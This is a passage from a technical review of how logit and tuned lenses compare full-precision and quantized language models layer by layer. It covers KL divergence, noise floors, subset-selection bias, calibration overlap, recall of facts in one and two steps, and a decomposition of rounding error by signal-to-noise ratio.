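Fitting a lens to a quantized model needs no special method, because weight-only quantization leaves the hidden states in 16 bits. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) fitted a J-lens to a 4-bit AWQ copy of DeepSeek V3 using 100 WikiText prompts. The model had to add two numbers that the prompt did not state, with filler dots before the answer. On the 244 questions that the model answered correctly, the J-lens identified the first number 77.5% of the time at the best layer and position, and the logit lens 78.7%. For the second number, the J-lens reached 59.8% and the logit lens 57.8%. The paper also repeated its logit-lens analysis on an 8-bit version and found the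 same pattern across layers and positions. Neither test shows how well a full-precision model's lens works on its quantized copy, because neither moved a lens from one precision to another.

Refitting a lens also adds noise. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, trained tuned lenses on GPT-2 small with three random seeds. The KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's output at the final layer ranged from 0.039 to 0.049. They also trained a lens that builds its matrix differently but has the same number of learned weights. Its divergence averaged 0.539 over 12 layers, compared with 0.543 for the ordinary lens, but the two lenses gave the same top token only 79.3% of the time on the same model.

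If separately fitted lenses disagree on a fifth of the top tokens between an original and a quantized model, the fitting alone could be the cause. Two lenses of the same type would probably agree more often than these did, and fitting several such lenses to each model with different seeds would show how much more often. Comparing the learned matrices directly does not avoid the problem. As Pettyjohn and colleagues point out, two quite different matrices can give nearly identical predictions, because they only have to agree on hidden states that the model produces.

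### Measuring the difference at each layer

Let p_ℓ be the prediction decoded from the full-precision model after layer ℓ, and q_ℓ the one decoded from the quantized model. The common measures are:

- KL divergence, KL(p_ℓ ‖ q_ℓ), averaged over token positions.
- Top-token agreement, the share of positions where p_ℓ and q_ℓ have the same most likely token.
- The probability and rank of the right answer in each prediction, for questions with a known one-token answer.
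- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the actual next token, averaged over the text, which is the logarithm of perplexity.
- The first layer of divergence, meaning the first layer from which the difference stays above the noise floor (the difference between runs that ought to agree) all the way to the output.

The following example has two dimensions and leaves out normalization. The unembedding rows for tokens A, B and C are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). At some layer, the full-precision model's hidden state is (2, 1) and the quantized model's is (1.4, 1.5).

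| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision logit | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Quantized logit | 1.4 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| Full-precision probability | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| Quantized probability | 46.2% | 51.0% | 2.8% |

The top token changes from A to B. With natural logarithms, which give the result in nats, the KL divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = 0.721 · ln(0.721/0.462) + 0.265 · ln(0.265/0.510) + 0.013 · ln(0.013/0.028) ≈ 0.14

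This equals 0.20 bits. The reverse order, KL(q ‖ p), gives 0.15 nats.

If A is the right answer, its rank falls from first to second and the NLL rises from 0.33 to 0.77. If B is the right answer, the NLL falls from 1.33 to 0.67, so quantization improved the prediction. The KL divergence is 0.14 in both cases because it measures how much the prediction changed, not whether it improved.

If A, B and C each came next as often as the full-precision model predicts, the average NLL would rise by exactly the KL divergence. This helps explain why Chang and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.97 between the rise in NLL and the KL divergence between the final outputs when they measured quantization error on whole texts. Because the two agreed so closely, they used NLL, which takes less computation. The two measures may agree less well at intermediate layers, where the decoded probabilities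 can be far from the actual frequencies of tokens.

The meaning of a KL curve also depends on the reference distribution. Comparing q_ℓ with p_ℓ shows how much the models differ at the same depth, while comparing q_ℓ with the full-precision model's final output shows how close the quantized model has come to that output by layer ℓ. The second distance is large in early layers even without quantization, so it should be plotted alongside the same curve for the full-precision model.

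The first layer at which the two models diverge depends on the threshold for divergence. Chang and colleagues plotted both models' average NLL by layer for the 40-layer Mistral-12B, quantized to 3 bits with AWQ, and saw no obvious gap before layer 33. Fixing a numerical threshold in advance would make such a result easier to reproduce. The damage may also begin before the gap appears, because a lens may not detect errors in directions that barely affect the logits.

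### Measuring the noise floor

Even two runs of the same 16-bit model can differ slightly. Each operation's result is rounded, so a sum can change with the order of its additions, which can depend on the software, the chip and the batch size. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares the outputs of the same model at two numerical precisions. At the steps where the outputs diverged, the logits differed by about 0.026. The paper traces the divergence to the last transformer layer, the final norm and the multiplication by the unembedding matrix. Since this noise can vary with depth, a single value measured at the output is a poor estimate of the noise floor at other layers.

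Repeating the full-precision run with a different batch size gives a lower bound on the noise. Running the 16-bit weights in the quantized model's software, as Blagojevich and Sunderland did with Clef, gives an estimate that also includes any effect of the software.

An 8-bit copy is another useful baseline. In the layer-wise plots in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, the 8-bit curve almost coincides with the 16-bit one, so a clear gap at 4 bits is unlikely to come from the measurement. But 8-bit rounding also changes the model, so this baseline can overstate measurement error in small models, which are more sensitive to rounding.

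One can also remove the software difference entirely by expanding the rounded weights to 16-bit numbers and loading them into the same program as the original. In a check of this kind, *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* records the rounding error of every layer's weights, adds the errors to the 16-bit weights of one model, and tests whether this reproduces the 4-bit model's results. Other runs shuffle the errors or reverse their signs, which pushes each weight the opposite way by the same amount. In a layer-wise comparison, these runs would help separate the effect of the particular rounding errors from the effect of any disturbance of similar size.

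### Near-ties

Near-ties distort top-token agreement just as they distort flip counts. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* assumes that a lower-ranked token can become the top token only if the disturbance to the logits is larger than the gap between the two tokens' logits. The table below uses the same three-token unembedding as before.

| Full-precision state | Quantized state | Top token | KL divergence (nats) |
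|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1.4, 1.5) | A becomes B | 0.14 |
| (1.05, 1) | (1, 1.05) | A becomes B | 0.001 |
| (3, 0) | (1, 0.5) | stays A | 0.38 |

Top-token agreement alone would be a misleading measure of how much the predictions differ in the second and third rows. In the second row, the top token changes although the two predictions are almost identical. In the third, it stays the same although the probability of A falls from 95% to 57%.

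Near-ties between the top tokens matter most at layers where the decoded prediction is spread over many tokens. Agreement can be low there even for an 8-bit copy, so a low value at 4 bits is hard to interpret without the 8-bit value at the same layer. One option is to report agreement separately for positions where the full-precision model's top token has a clear lead. The selection should use only the full-precision model's lead, because also requiring a clear lead in the quantized model would exclude some of the positions that quantization damaged.

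The same problem arises when ranking whole models. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio of the hidden states predicts which of two quantized models retains more of its performance. They excluded pairs whose retention differed by less than one percentage point.

### When the choice of examples fixes the result

Researchers often study quantization failures by selecting the questions that the full-precision model gets right and the quantized model gets wrong. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou and colleagues used factual prompts such as "The capital of [X] is". Llama-3.1-8B answered 7,777 of these correctly at 16 bits. Of those, the 4-bit GPTQ copy got 5,661 right (the "robust subset") and 2,116 wrong (the "failure subset").

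On the failure subset, the 16-bit model scores 100% and the 4-bit model 0% by definition. The 0% doesn't measure how much damage quantization did, since the 4-bit model kept 72.8% of the 16-bit model's correct answers. The subset also leaves out every question that the 4-bit model got right and the 16-bit model got wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that such gains were almost as common as losses.

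Keeping Llama's first two layers at 8 bits raised accuracy on the failure subset from 0% to 67.9%. This is a large effect, but any intervention can only raise a score that starts at 0%, and some of the gain could occur without any real repair. Many of these questions were probably near-ties, so a second 4-bit copy made with different calibration text would get some of them right by chance. That copy's score on the same 2,116 questions would be a better baseline than 0%. Applying the intervention to the robust subset would also help, by showing how many correct answers it makes wrong.

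Layer-wise curves have the same problem. On the failure subset, by definition, the full-precision model ranks the right answer first at its output and the quantized model does not. The final gap is therefore guaranteed, and only the way the curves reach it across the layers is informative. On the robust subset, both models rank the right answer first at the output by definition, which makes them look more alike than they are. A curve for all the questions should accompany the curves for the two subsets.

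Chang and colleagues instead selected texts by how much quantization raised their NLL. Their large-error set contains the 1,000 of 10,000 FineWeb texts with the largest increases, and their control set is a sample of 1,000 from the lower half. This method also guarantees a difference between the sets, and some texts could have qualified for the large-error set only because of chance errors in one quantized copy.

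Their results let us check this, because they selected the texts with 3-bit AWQ and then also tested 3-bit NormalFloat on the same texts. The table shows the perplexity of Llama3-8B.

| | 16-bit | 3-bit AWQ | 3-bit NormalFloat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 texts | 9.57 | 12.13 | 12.45 |
| Large-error set, selected with AWQ | 5.62 | 10.68 | 11.02 |

Perplexity on the selected texts nearly doubled with NormalFloat, as it did with AWQ, even though NormalFloat was not used to select them. If chance errors in the AWQ copy had determined the selection, the increase with NormalFloat would have been much smaller. Other studies could adopt the same simple safeguard by selecting examples with one quantized model and measuring on another.

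### Calibration text

GPTQ and AWQ use calibration text to decide how to round, so their error may be lower on similar text than on other text. Testing on similar text would then underestimate the damage and favor these methods over round-to-nearest and NormalFloat, which use no calibration text.

Chang and colleagues chose FineWeb because none of their methods used it for calibration. GPTQ used C4 and AWQ used the Pile. FineWeb could still overlap with C4, since both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Zhou and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on 128 sequences from C4 and tested on short factual prompts, which differ much more from the calibration text than FineWeb does.

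WikiText-2 needs particular care because researchers use it both to calibrate models and to compare them. *LogbQuant* (2026), which proposes a logarithmic grid for the weights, reports scores after calibration on WikiText-2 to match earlier work. Zhou and colleagues used its test portion to compare hidden states. Even if the calibration and test portions share no articles, they have the same style and formatting, so a model calibrated on one may look better preserved on the other than it would on code or conversation.

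## What the layer-wise predictions show at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Three studies compare full-precision and quantized models layer by layer in enough detail to show how the damage changes with the number of bits. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou and colleagues tracked the right answer to factual questions through the layers of models quantized to between 8 and 2 bits. Chang and colleagues tracked the average prediction error on web text across layers at 3 and 4 bits. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly each layer recalls facts at 8 and 4 bits.

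| | Models | Quantization | Test material | What they read from the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, with checks on Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B | GPTQ at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits; AWQ at 4, 3 and 2 bits on Llama | Short factual prompts in 39 relations | Probability and rank of the right answer |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-12B, Llama3-70B | AWQ, GPTQ and NormalFloat at 3 and 4 bits; EfficientQAT at 3 bits | 10,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens | NLL of the actual next token, in the upper half of the layers |
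| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama3-8B (chat versions) | GPTQ and bitsandbytes at 8 and 4 bits; AWQ at 4 bits | 9,696 one-step and 45,595 two-step factual questions | Log-probability of an intermediate name; contributions of single neurons |

EfficientQAT fine-tunes the model while quantizing it, so it is not a post-training method. Bitsandbytes is a library that rounds a model's weights as it loads them. Its 8-bit mode also rounds most of the inputs to each matrix.

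### The right answer from 8 bits down to 2

Zhou and colleagues took their facts from Pararel, which covers relations such as a person's birthplace or a country's capital. For each relation they used one wording that puts the answer last, such as "[X] was born in". GPTQ rounded the weights in groups of 128. The table gives the size of each model's robust subset (facts it answers correctly at both 16 and 4 bits) and failure subset (facts it answers correctly only at 16 bits).

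| Model | Right at 16 bits | Also right at 4 bits | Wrong at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7,777 | 5,661 | 2,116 (27%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,055 | 3,558 | 497 (12%) |
| Mistral-7B | 4,294 | 3,787 | 507 (12%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6,375 | 5,601 | 774 (12%) |

They then decoded every layer of Llama with the logit lens. The 8-bit curves for the right answer's probability and rank lie almost on top of the 16-bit ones. The 4-bit curves also stay close to the 16-bit ones on questions the 4-bit copy got right. On the questions it got wrong, the right answer still emerges in the middle-to-late layers, but its probability stays lower and its rank improves more slowly. At 2 bits, the probability stays near zero and the rank in the tens of thousands in every layer.

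The team describes the lens as a direct projection through the unembedding. If they left out the final norm, the probabilities would be distorted and the ranks would be more reliable.

The final output shows the same contrast. On four relations, the right answer usually stayed among the 4-bit copy's top five tokens but fell to a rank in the thousands at 2 bits. A random ordering of Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would put the answer near rank 64,000 on average. However, the 2-bit copy mostly produced very common tokens such as "the" and the full stop, and ranking tokens only by how common they are could also put a country's name in the thousands. The 2-bit rank is therefore little evidence that the copy retained any of the fact.

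We cannot tell from the flat 2-bit curve which layer lost the fact. Even in the 16-bit model, the answer becomes readable only in the middle-to-late layers, so a quantized curve cannot show a loss in the early layers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that 2-bit rounding destroys the signal in the early layers, and they treat this as a different kind of failure from the weakened signal at 4 bits, but they need other experiments to support that.

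The 4-bit curves also need careful reading. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, warns that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks high in the middle of the network. Something similar happened in 4-bit copies whose most sensitive weights the team kept at higher precision. The share of questions for which the right answer ranked first fell in the last layers, after rising earlier.

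The layer-wise evidence on factual answers at 3 bits comes from AWQ. On the 2,116 Llama questions that 4-bit GPTQ got wrong, AWQ scored 28.17% at 4 bits, 18.01% at 3 bits and zero at 2 bits. The 3-bit curves resemble the 4-bit ones, with the answer's probability rising in the deeper layers but staying below the 16-bit curve. The 2-bit curve is again flat.

The repair described earlier, keeping Llama's first two layers at 8 bits, raised accuracy on these questions to 67.9%. A better baseline for that result than zero is the 28.17% that an ordinary 4-bit AWQ copy gets right.

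A curve for a one-token answer can understate the damage from 3-bit quantization. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and multi-step math problems (GSM8K), presumably with GPTQ, their main method.

| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 63.42% | 56.79% |
| 4 bits | 61.44% | 51.33% |
| 3 bits | 49.11% | 10.16% |
| 2 bits | 24.18% | 0.99% |

At 3 bits, the model keeps about 63% of its above-chance score on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, but only 18% of its GSM8K score. The 16-bit model's median math solution took 77 tokens, and one wrong token can make the rest of the solution wrong. A layer-wise comparison on the first answer token would miss most of the loss on GSM8K.

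### Different methods damage the same texts

Different quantization methods tend to cause the largest errors on the same texts, which would be unlikely if rounding errors were random noise. Chang and colleagues measured the error on each of their 10,000 FineWeb texts as the rise in its average NLL. For each model, they correlated the errors of one quantized copy with those of another. The correlation averaged 0.82 across 50 pairs of copies, so one method's errors account for about two-thirds of the variance in another's. They also compared the lists of the 1,000 texts with the largest errors. The last column below converts their overlap figures into approximate numbers of shared texts; unrelated lists would share about 100.

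| Model | Average correlation | Range | Shared among the worst 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.84 | about 460 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.98 | about 660 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.85 | 0.78 to 0.95 | about 800 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.96 | about 800 |

The pairs include copies with different numbers of bits and quite different rounding procedures. On Llama3-8B, for example, the 3-bit errors of NormalFloat and EfficientQAT had a correlation of 0.96. Changing the settings of GPTQ on 3-bit Qwen2.5-7B made little difference to the errors, which had an average correlation of 0.93 between variants. On Llama3-70B, the pattern also held for scientific papers (0.69) and web pages about mathematics (0.89).

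The results on factual prompts in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* support the same conclusion. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama answered incorrectly 27% of the questions it had answered correctly before quantization. With AWQ, it answered 28% of those missed questions correctly, compared with the roughly 73% expected if AWQ lost about as many questions as GPTQ and the two methods' failures were unrelated.

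So the full-precision model and the text together largely determine where quantization will do damage. Part of the reason may be that every method's error is measured from the same full-precision NLL, which has more room to rise when the original model predicts a text very well. On Llama3-70B, Chang and colleagues found that texts with a full-precision NLL of 4 or more had small errors, averaging 0.14 with 3-bit AWQ and 0.30 with 3-bit GPTQ, while many texts with an NLL of 1 or less had large errors. They also found that error was strongly linked to the size of the residual stream, with the worst-hit texts having smaller hidden states in the upper layers of the full-precision model.

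A text's topic explains little about how badly quantization affects it. The worst-hit texts of Mistral-12B and Llama3-70B covered all 24 topics of an automatic classifier, and no topic made up more than 12% of them. On PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works of varying popularity, 3-bit copies of Mistral-12B lost more than ten points of accuracy on subjects of middling to high popularity and lost the least on the most obscure and most famous ones. The small loss on obscure subjects may be partly a floor effect, since accuracy can't fall far if it was already low before quantization.

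### Recalling facts in one and two steps

Wang and colleagues studied factual recall with a wider set of measures. Their first test uses LRE, a collection of facts in 26 relations, with one-step questions such as who runs a given company.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit bitsandbytes | 8-bit GPTQ | 4-bit bitsandbytes | 4-bit GPTQ | 4-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.25% | 63.01% | 63.22% | 60.72% | 60.10% | 60.60% |
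| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.08% | 73.06% | 73.03% | 70.33% | 25.20% | 70.61% |
| Llama3-8B | 77.62% | 76.95% | – | 72.19% | 71.39% | 71.83% |

The 8-bit copies lose almost nothing, and most 4-bit copies lose between 2.5 and 6.2 points. The 4-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B, however, falls to 25.20%. Rounding is an unlikely cause, because this copy does nearly as well as the original on the two-step questions below. A faulty file or loading problem is more plausible.

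The paper labels the GPTQ copy of Llama as 8-bit in its results but as 4-bit in its list of models. The table above lists it as 4-bit because its score matches those of the other 4-bit copies and is well below that of the 8-bit copy.

These numbers don't clearly support two of the paper's general claims. The paper reports larger losses in smaller models of the same family, but with bitsandbytes at 4 bits, the smaller Qwen model lost 2.5 points and the larger one lost 2.8. With AWQ, the losses were 2.7 and 2.5. The paper also says bitsandbytes preserves recall best, but at 4 bits its results are within half a point of AWQ's on all three models.

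The finding that quantization does the most damage to facts a model already recalled unreliably is better supported. Qwen2.5-7B named a person's mother correctly 39% of the time at 16 bits and 32% to 34% at 4 bits, while it kept a perfect score on capital cities. There are exceptions, such as the evolutions of Pokémon characters, where its accuracy fell from 100% to between 89% and 95%.

The second test asks for a fact that depends on another fact. It comes from Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, who built 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first hop identifies the singer, Stevie Wonder, and the second finds his mother, Lula. The prompt never names Stevie Wonder, so Yang and colleagues looked for him inside the model with an entity recall score:

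EntRec_ℓ = log softmax( W_U · Norm(z_ℓ) )[first token of the name]

The score is the natural log of the probability that the logit lens assigns to one token at the position where the description ends (here, the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'"). If the lens gives "Stevie" a probability of 2% in the original model and 1% in a quantized copy, the score falls from −3.91 to −4.61.

A high score may only mean that the model is biased toward a common name. Yang and colleagues therefore checked whether the score rose when the prompt named the right song instead of another one, such as "Thriller". In LLaMA-2 7B, it rose in up to 71% of cases, depending on the layer, where chance would give 50%. They also altered hidden states to raise the score. In about 60% of cases, this moved the model's answer closer to its answer to a direct question about Stevie Wonder's mother. The score therefore does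 indicate recall, but only loosely.

At each layer, Wang and colleagues plot the plain difference in this score between each quantized copy and the original. Without the song swap, a copy's general shift toward or away from the name would look like a change in recall. The curves follow no common pattern. In Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ and AWQ lowered recall more than bitsandbytes did. In Llama3-8B, the quantized copies scored lower than the original in the shallow layers and much higher in the deep ones. The two bitsandbytes copies of Llama still gave fewer correct two-step answers than the original, so the higher score did not mean better recall.

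The order of the hops is also hard to read from such curves. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) decoded hidden states at the last token of multi-step questions and found that entities from later hops were often easier to read than those from earlier hops, even in shallow layers. A gap that appears for Lula before it appears for Stevie Wonder would therefore not prove that rounding damaged the second hop first.

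The accuracies on the separate hops are more informative, at least for Qwen.

| Copy | First hop | Second hop | Both hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, 16-bit | 35.23% | 40.45% | 24.72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit GPTQ | 32.22% | 45.19% | 23.29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AWQ | 24.69% | 35.61% | 21.80% |
| Llama3-8B, 16-bit | 7.79% | 21.39% | 4.45% |
| Llama3-8B, 8-bit bitsandbytes | 5.79% | 18.27% | 2.90% |
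| Llama3-8B, 4-bit bitsandbytes | 4.94% | 27.44% | 3.14% |
| Llama3-8B, GPTQ | 23.62% | 40.73% | 20.94% |
| Llama3-8B, AWQ | 22.35% | 37.79% | 19.56% |

Wang and colleagues report that quantization lowered first-hop accuracy by up to 30.08% and second-hop accuracy by 4.25% on average. The 30.08% must be a relative loss. The closest match is Qwen2.5-14B with AWQ, whose first-hop accuracy fell by 10.5 points, or 29.9% of its original score. Llama with 4-bit bitsandbytes lost 36.6%, which is more than the stated maximum. Comparing a maximum with an average also exaggerates the difference between the hops, since the same AWQ copy lost 12% on the second hop. Still, accuracy fell more on the first hop than on the second in the 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ copies of both Qwen models.

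The paper also reports that quantization sometimes improves recall, and suggests that rounding may act as a kind of regularization. In the most striking case, Llama3-8B answers 4.45% of the two-step questions correctly at 16 bits and about 20% with GPTQ or AWQ. That gain is probably an artifact. The low scores all come from the original model and the bitsandbytes copies, which the software makes from the original files, while the high scores come from two copies that someone else had quantized and uploaded. On the one-step questions, the 16-bit Llama beat all of its quantized copies. A difference in prompt format or settings between the downloads would explain the gain better than a benefit from rounding.

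Some other gains are small enough to be ordinary flips. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-7B from 93% to 97% on national currencies, but scores for that relation move in steps of about three points, so the gain is probably one more correct answer. 4-bit GPTQ raised Qwen2.5-14B from 40.45% to 45.19% on the second hop, which is too large a gain to explain this way. But the same quantized model failed on the one-step questions, so the gain is weak evidence that rounding helped.

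The two-step results cannot show whether bitsandbytes quantization is worse at 4 bits than at 8. For both Qwen models, the 4-bit and 8-bit rows agree to the hundredth of a point in all three columns. Two differently rounded models would almost never match this closely on tens of thousands of prompts, so one set of results was probably entered or run twice.

### Where the difference becomes visible

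Chang and colleagues' curves show most clearly the depth at which a quantized model diverges from the original. They decoded layers 20 to 39 (the last layer) of Mistral-12B and its 3-bit AWQ copy, using the 1,000 texts most affected by quantization and 1,000 control texts.

In the full-precision model, the worst-hit texts had a higher NLL than the controls until about layer 36, where their NLL began to drop sharply. The gap between the original and quantized models on these texts was not obvious before layer 33, but it reached 0.44 nats per token at the output (a perplexity of 5.60 for the original and 8.67 for the quantized model). The two models stayed closer together on the controls. The other three models also showed the steep late drop on their worst-hit texts.

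Chang and colleagues conclude that the texts quantization harms most depend on the late layers to finish the prediction, so their hidden states must stay precise through more layers. An experiment in *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) gives reason not to generalize this. Deng used 278 pairs of short prompts that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the right answer, and measured with the logit lens how strongly the unquantized model's middle layers favored the wrong answer before the late layers corrected it.

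When Deng replaced the MLP matrices in the late layers with low-rank approximations, the prompts with the largest lean were three to seven times as likely to fail. The lean did not predict which prompts failed under 8-bit or 3-bit rounding. For 4-bit rounding and finer-grained 3-bit rounding, the model's final margin was a better predictor, with a correlation of about −0.3.

The two results are compatible, because a prediction can form late without first favoring a wrong answer. Deng's main 3-bit test also used a coarse round-to-nearest grid that cut accuracy to between 45% and 59%, and with that much damage, differences between prompts may no longer matter. Still, his result means a late correction in the original model's curve is not enough to predict a quantization failure.

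The neuron measurements in *Through a Compressed Lens* also put the largest losses late in the network. Wang and colleagues used a contribution score from Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. A neuron in an MLP is one entry of the vector that enters the down projection, and it adds a multiple of one column of that matrix to the residual stream. If x is the stream before this addition and v is what the neuron adds, then

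contribution = log p(answer | x + v) − log p(answer | x)

where both probabilities come from decoding with the unembedding. The score picks out neurons that matter. In Llama-7B, setting the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons to zero cut the average probability of the right answer from 21.5% to 9.2%.

Wang and colleagues examined four relations where quantization had lowered accuracy, such as a person's father and an athlete's position. They found the 300 highest-scoring MLP neurons in the original model, took the lowest of those scores as a threshold, and counted how many neurons in each layer of the quantized copies still exceeded it. The counts fell most in the last layers. They also added up the contributions within each layer. The total fell most in the final two of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers. In Llama3-8B, it fell in the middle-to-late layers and rose in the last ones. The paper's summary,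 that quantization mainly affects the last layers, therefore fits Qwen better than Llama.

The score would tend to show damage in the late layers, wherever the damage starts. In unquantized Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou found the highest-scoring neurons only in layers 17 to 31 of 32, and scores in layers without such neurons have little room to fall. They also found that neurons in shallower layers help activate these late neurons without contributing to the answer directly. If rounding disturbs the shallow neurons, the late neurons' scores fall even when their own weights are exact.

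A neuron's score can also change even when its output stays the same. Suppose a neuron raises the answer's logit by 1. If the answer's probability was 10%, it rises to 23%, and the neuron's score is 0.84. If it was 90%, it rises to 96%, and the score is only 0.07. So when rounding weakens the answer in earlier layers, an unchanged neuron near the output can get a higher score. This may partly explain why the last layers of Llama3-8B appeared to contribute more after quantization.

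Wang and colleagues suggest instead that Llama and Qwen store facts in different places. They may be right, but comparing model families by their decoded values is risky. On Llama-3-8B, Deng measured a lean of 0.72 toward the wrong answer with the logit lens. When he moved the same hidden states into a neutral prompt and measured which answer the model then favored, the lean was only 0.023. Comparing a model with its quantized copy is safer, because most of the lens's bias should affect both.

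Layer-wise readouts can show the depth at which quantization changes a decodable prediction, usually a late layer for the answers and texts in these studies, but not where the error began. Before the late layers, the original model's prediction is often poor, so an error there can do little to make it worse. An error from layer 5 and an error from layer 32 could therefore both first appear as a gap at layer 33. Chang and colleagues checked this by returning all the weights from layer 33 onward to 16 bits. Most of the rise in perplexity remained, so most of the damage must have come from the rounded weights of earlier layers, where the curves had shown no obvious gap.

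## How rounding errors arise and build up across layers

Subtracting the full-precision model's hidden state from the quantized model's at each layer gives the error in every direction, including errors that have not yet changed a prediction a lens can read. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues measured this error and separated the part each layer adds from the part it receives from earlier layers.

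The experiment used 76 quantized copies of ten Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, tested on up to 11 benchmarks. GPTQ was applied to all ten models at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits. Round-to-nearest, AWQ and SpQR were each applied to six of the models at 4 and 3 bits.

### Measuring the error against the signal

The same error does more harm to a small value than to a large one, so the team divided the energy of the full-precision hidden state by the energy of the error, where energy means a sum of squares. This is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). For channel c of the hidden state (one of its d entries) at layer ℓ, with the sums running over all token positions p, it is

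SNR_(ℓ,c) = 10 · log₁₀( Σ_p h_(p,c)² / Σ_p (ĥ_(p,c) − h_(p,c))² )

Here h comes from the full-precision model and ĥ from the quantized one, and the result is in decibels. At 20 decibels, the error has 1% of the signal's energy, so it is about a tenth as large as the signal. At 0 decibels, the error and the signal are equally large.

Computing SNR per channel matters because a few channels of a hidden state are often far larger than the rest. Suppose one channel has energy 10,000 and error energy 10, while 99 other channels each have energy 1 and error energy 1. The large channel has an SNR of 30 decibels and the others have 0. Dividing total energy by total error energy gives 10,099 / 109, or 19.7 decibels, which looks good even though the error is as large as the signal in 99 of the 100 channels.

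Zhou and colleagues computed the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in two ways. The first takes a percentile of the channel SNRs in each layer, such as the median, and then takes the median of those values across layers. The second, which they call global energy, divides the total signal energy across all channels and layers by the total error energy.

### How well SNR orders quantized models

To test whether SNR tracks performance, the team compared pairs of settings that differed in only one respect and counted how often the setting with the higher SNR also kept more of its benchmark score. When only the number of bits differed, this happened in 98.3% of 177 pairs, regardless of how the team summarized SNR. Bit count alone would also order most of these pairs correctly, so the result is weaker evidence for SNR than the percentage suggests.

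Pairs with the same number of bits but different quantization methods are a harder test. The orders agreed in 86.8% to 89.4% of 189 such pairs, depending on the summary. The significance test that Zhou and colleagues applied assumes the pairs are independent, but most settings appear in several pairs, so the test somewhat overstates the certainty. Still, agreement this far above 50% is unlikely to be chance.

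The choice of summary statistic mattered most when the pairs differed in model size. Agreement was 87.7% to 89.2% with the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile of the channels, 67.7% with the 99th percentile, and 47.7% with global energy, which is no better than chance. A study that compares hidden-state errors between a small and a large model should therefore report the error in a typical channel, not a single ratio of total energies. The team chose typical channels after seeing these results, but the three middle percentiles gave such similar agreement that a lucky choice among them is not a serious concern.

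The test covers only order, so it does not establish a decibel value below which a model fails, and a difference of 3 decibels may correspond to different losses of accuracy in different models.

### What determines the error of a single matrix

The SNR of a hidden state reflects errors from many layers. To isolate the error from one matrix, Zhou and colleagues gave it the exact inputs from the full-precision model, so that any error in its output came only from its own rounded weights. They measured this error and call the result the source SNR.

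Take one row w of the matrix, and let δ be the rounding error in that row. For an input x, the exact output is w·x and the error is δ·x. Averaging the squares over all token positions gives

average of (w·x)² = wᵀΣw

average of (δ·x)² = δᵀΣδ

where Σ is the average of the matrix xxᵀ. Dividing Σ by its trace, which equals the average squared length of the inputs, gives a matrix Σ̄ that no longer depends on how long the inputs are. The same factor drops out of the numerator and denominator, so the ratio of the two averages stays the same. Multiplying and dividing by the squared lengths of w and δ then splits it into three factors:

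wᵀΣ̄w / δᵀΣ̄δ = ( ‖w‖² / ‖δ‖² ) · ( wᵀΣ̄w / ‖w‖² ) / ( δᵀΣ̄δ / ‖δ‖² )

In decibels, the factors become a sum:

source SNR = M + S − N

- M = 10 · log₁₀( ‖w‖² / ‖δ‖² ) is the size of the weights relative to their rounding error.
- S = 10 · log₁₀( wᵀΣ̄w / ‖w‖² ) is the strength of the signal, meaning how strongly the inputs point along the weights.
- N = 10 · log₁₀( δᵀΣ̄δ / ‖δ‖² ) is the alignment of the error with the inputs, meaning how strongly they point along the rounding error.

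The split is exact and assumes nothing about the distribution of the errors. S and N are never positive. If the error pointed in a random direction, N would be about −10 · log₁₀(d), where d is now the number of inputs to the matrix, or −36 decibels for 4,096 inputs. A higher N means that, for the given inputs, the error changes the matrix's output more than random noise of the same size would.

The four weights from the earlier example, 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04, show how the terms behave. The table gives them in decibels for two inputs, one with four ones and one whose second entry is 10. (Because of rounding, the last row is off by 0.1.)

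| Bits | Input | M | S | N | Source SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 24.6 | −9.4 | −9.7 | 24.9 |
| 4 | (1, 10, 1, 1) | 24.6 | −10.5 | −9.8 | 23.9 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 7.2 | −9.4 | −12.1 | 9.9 |
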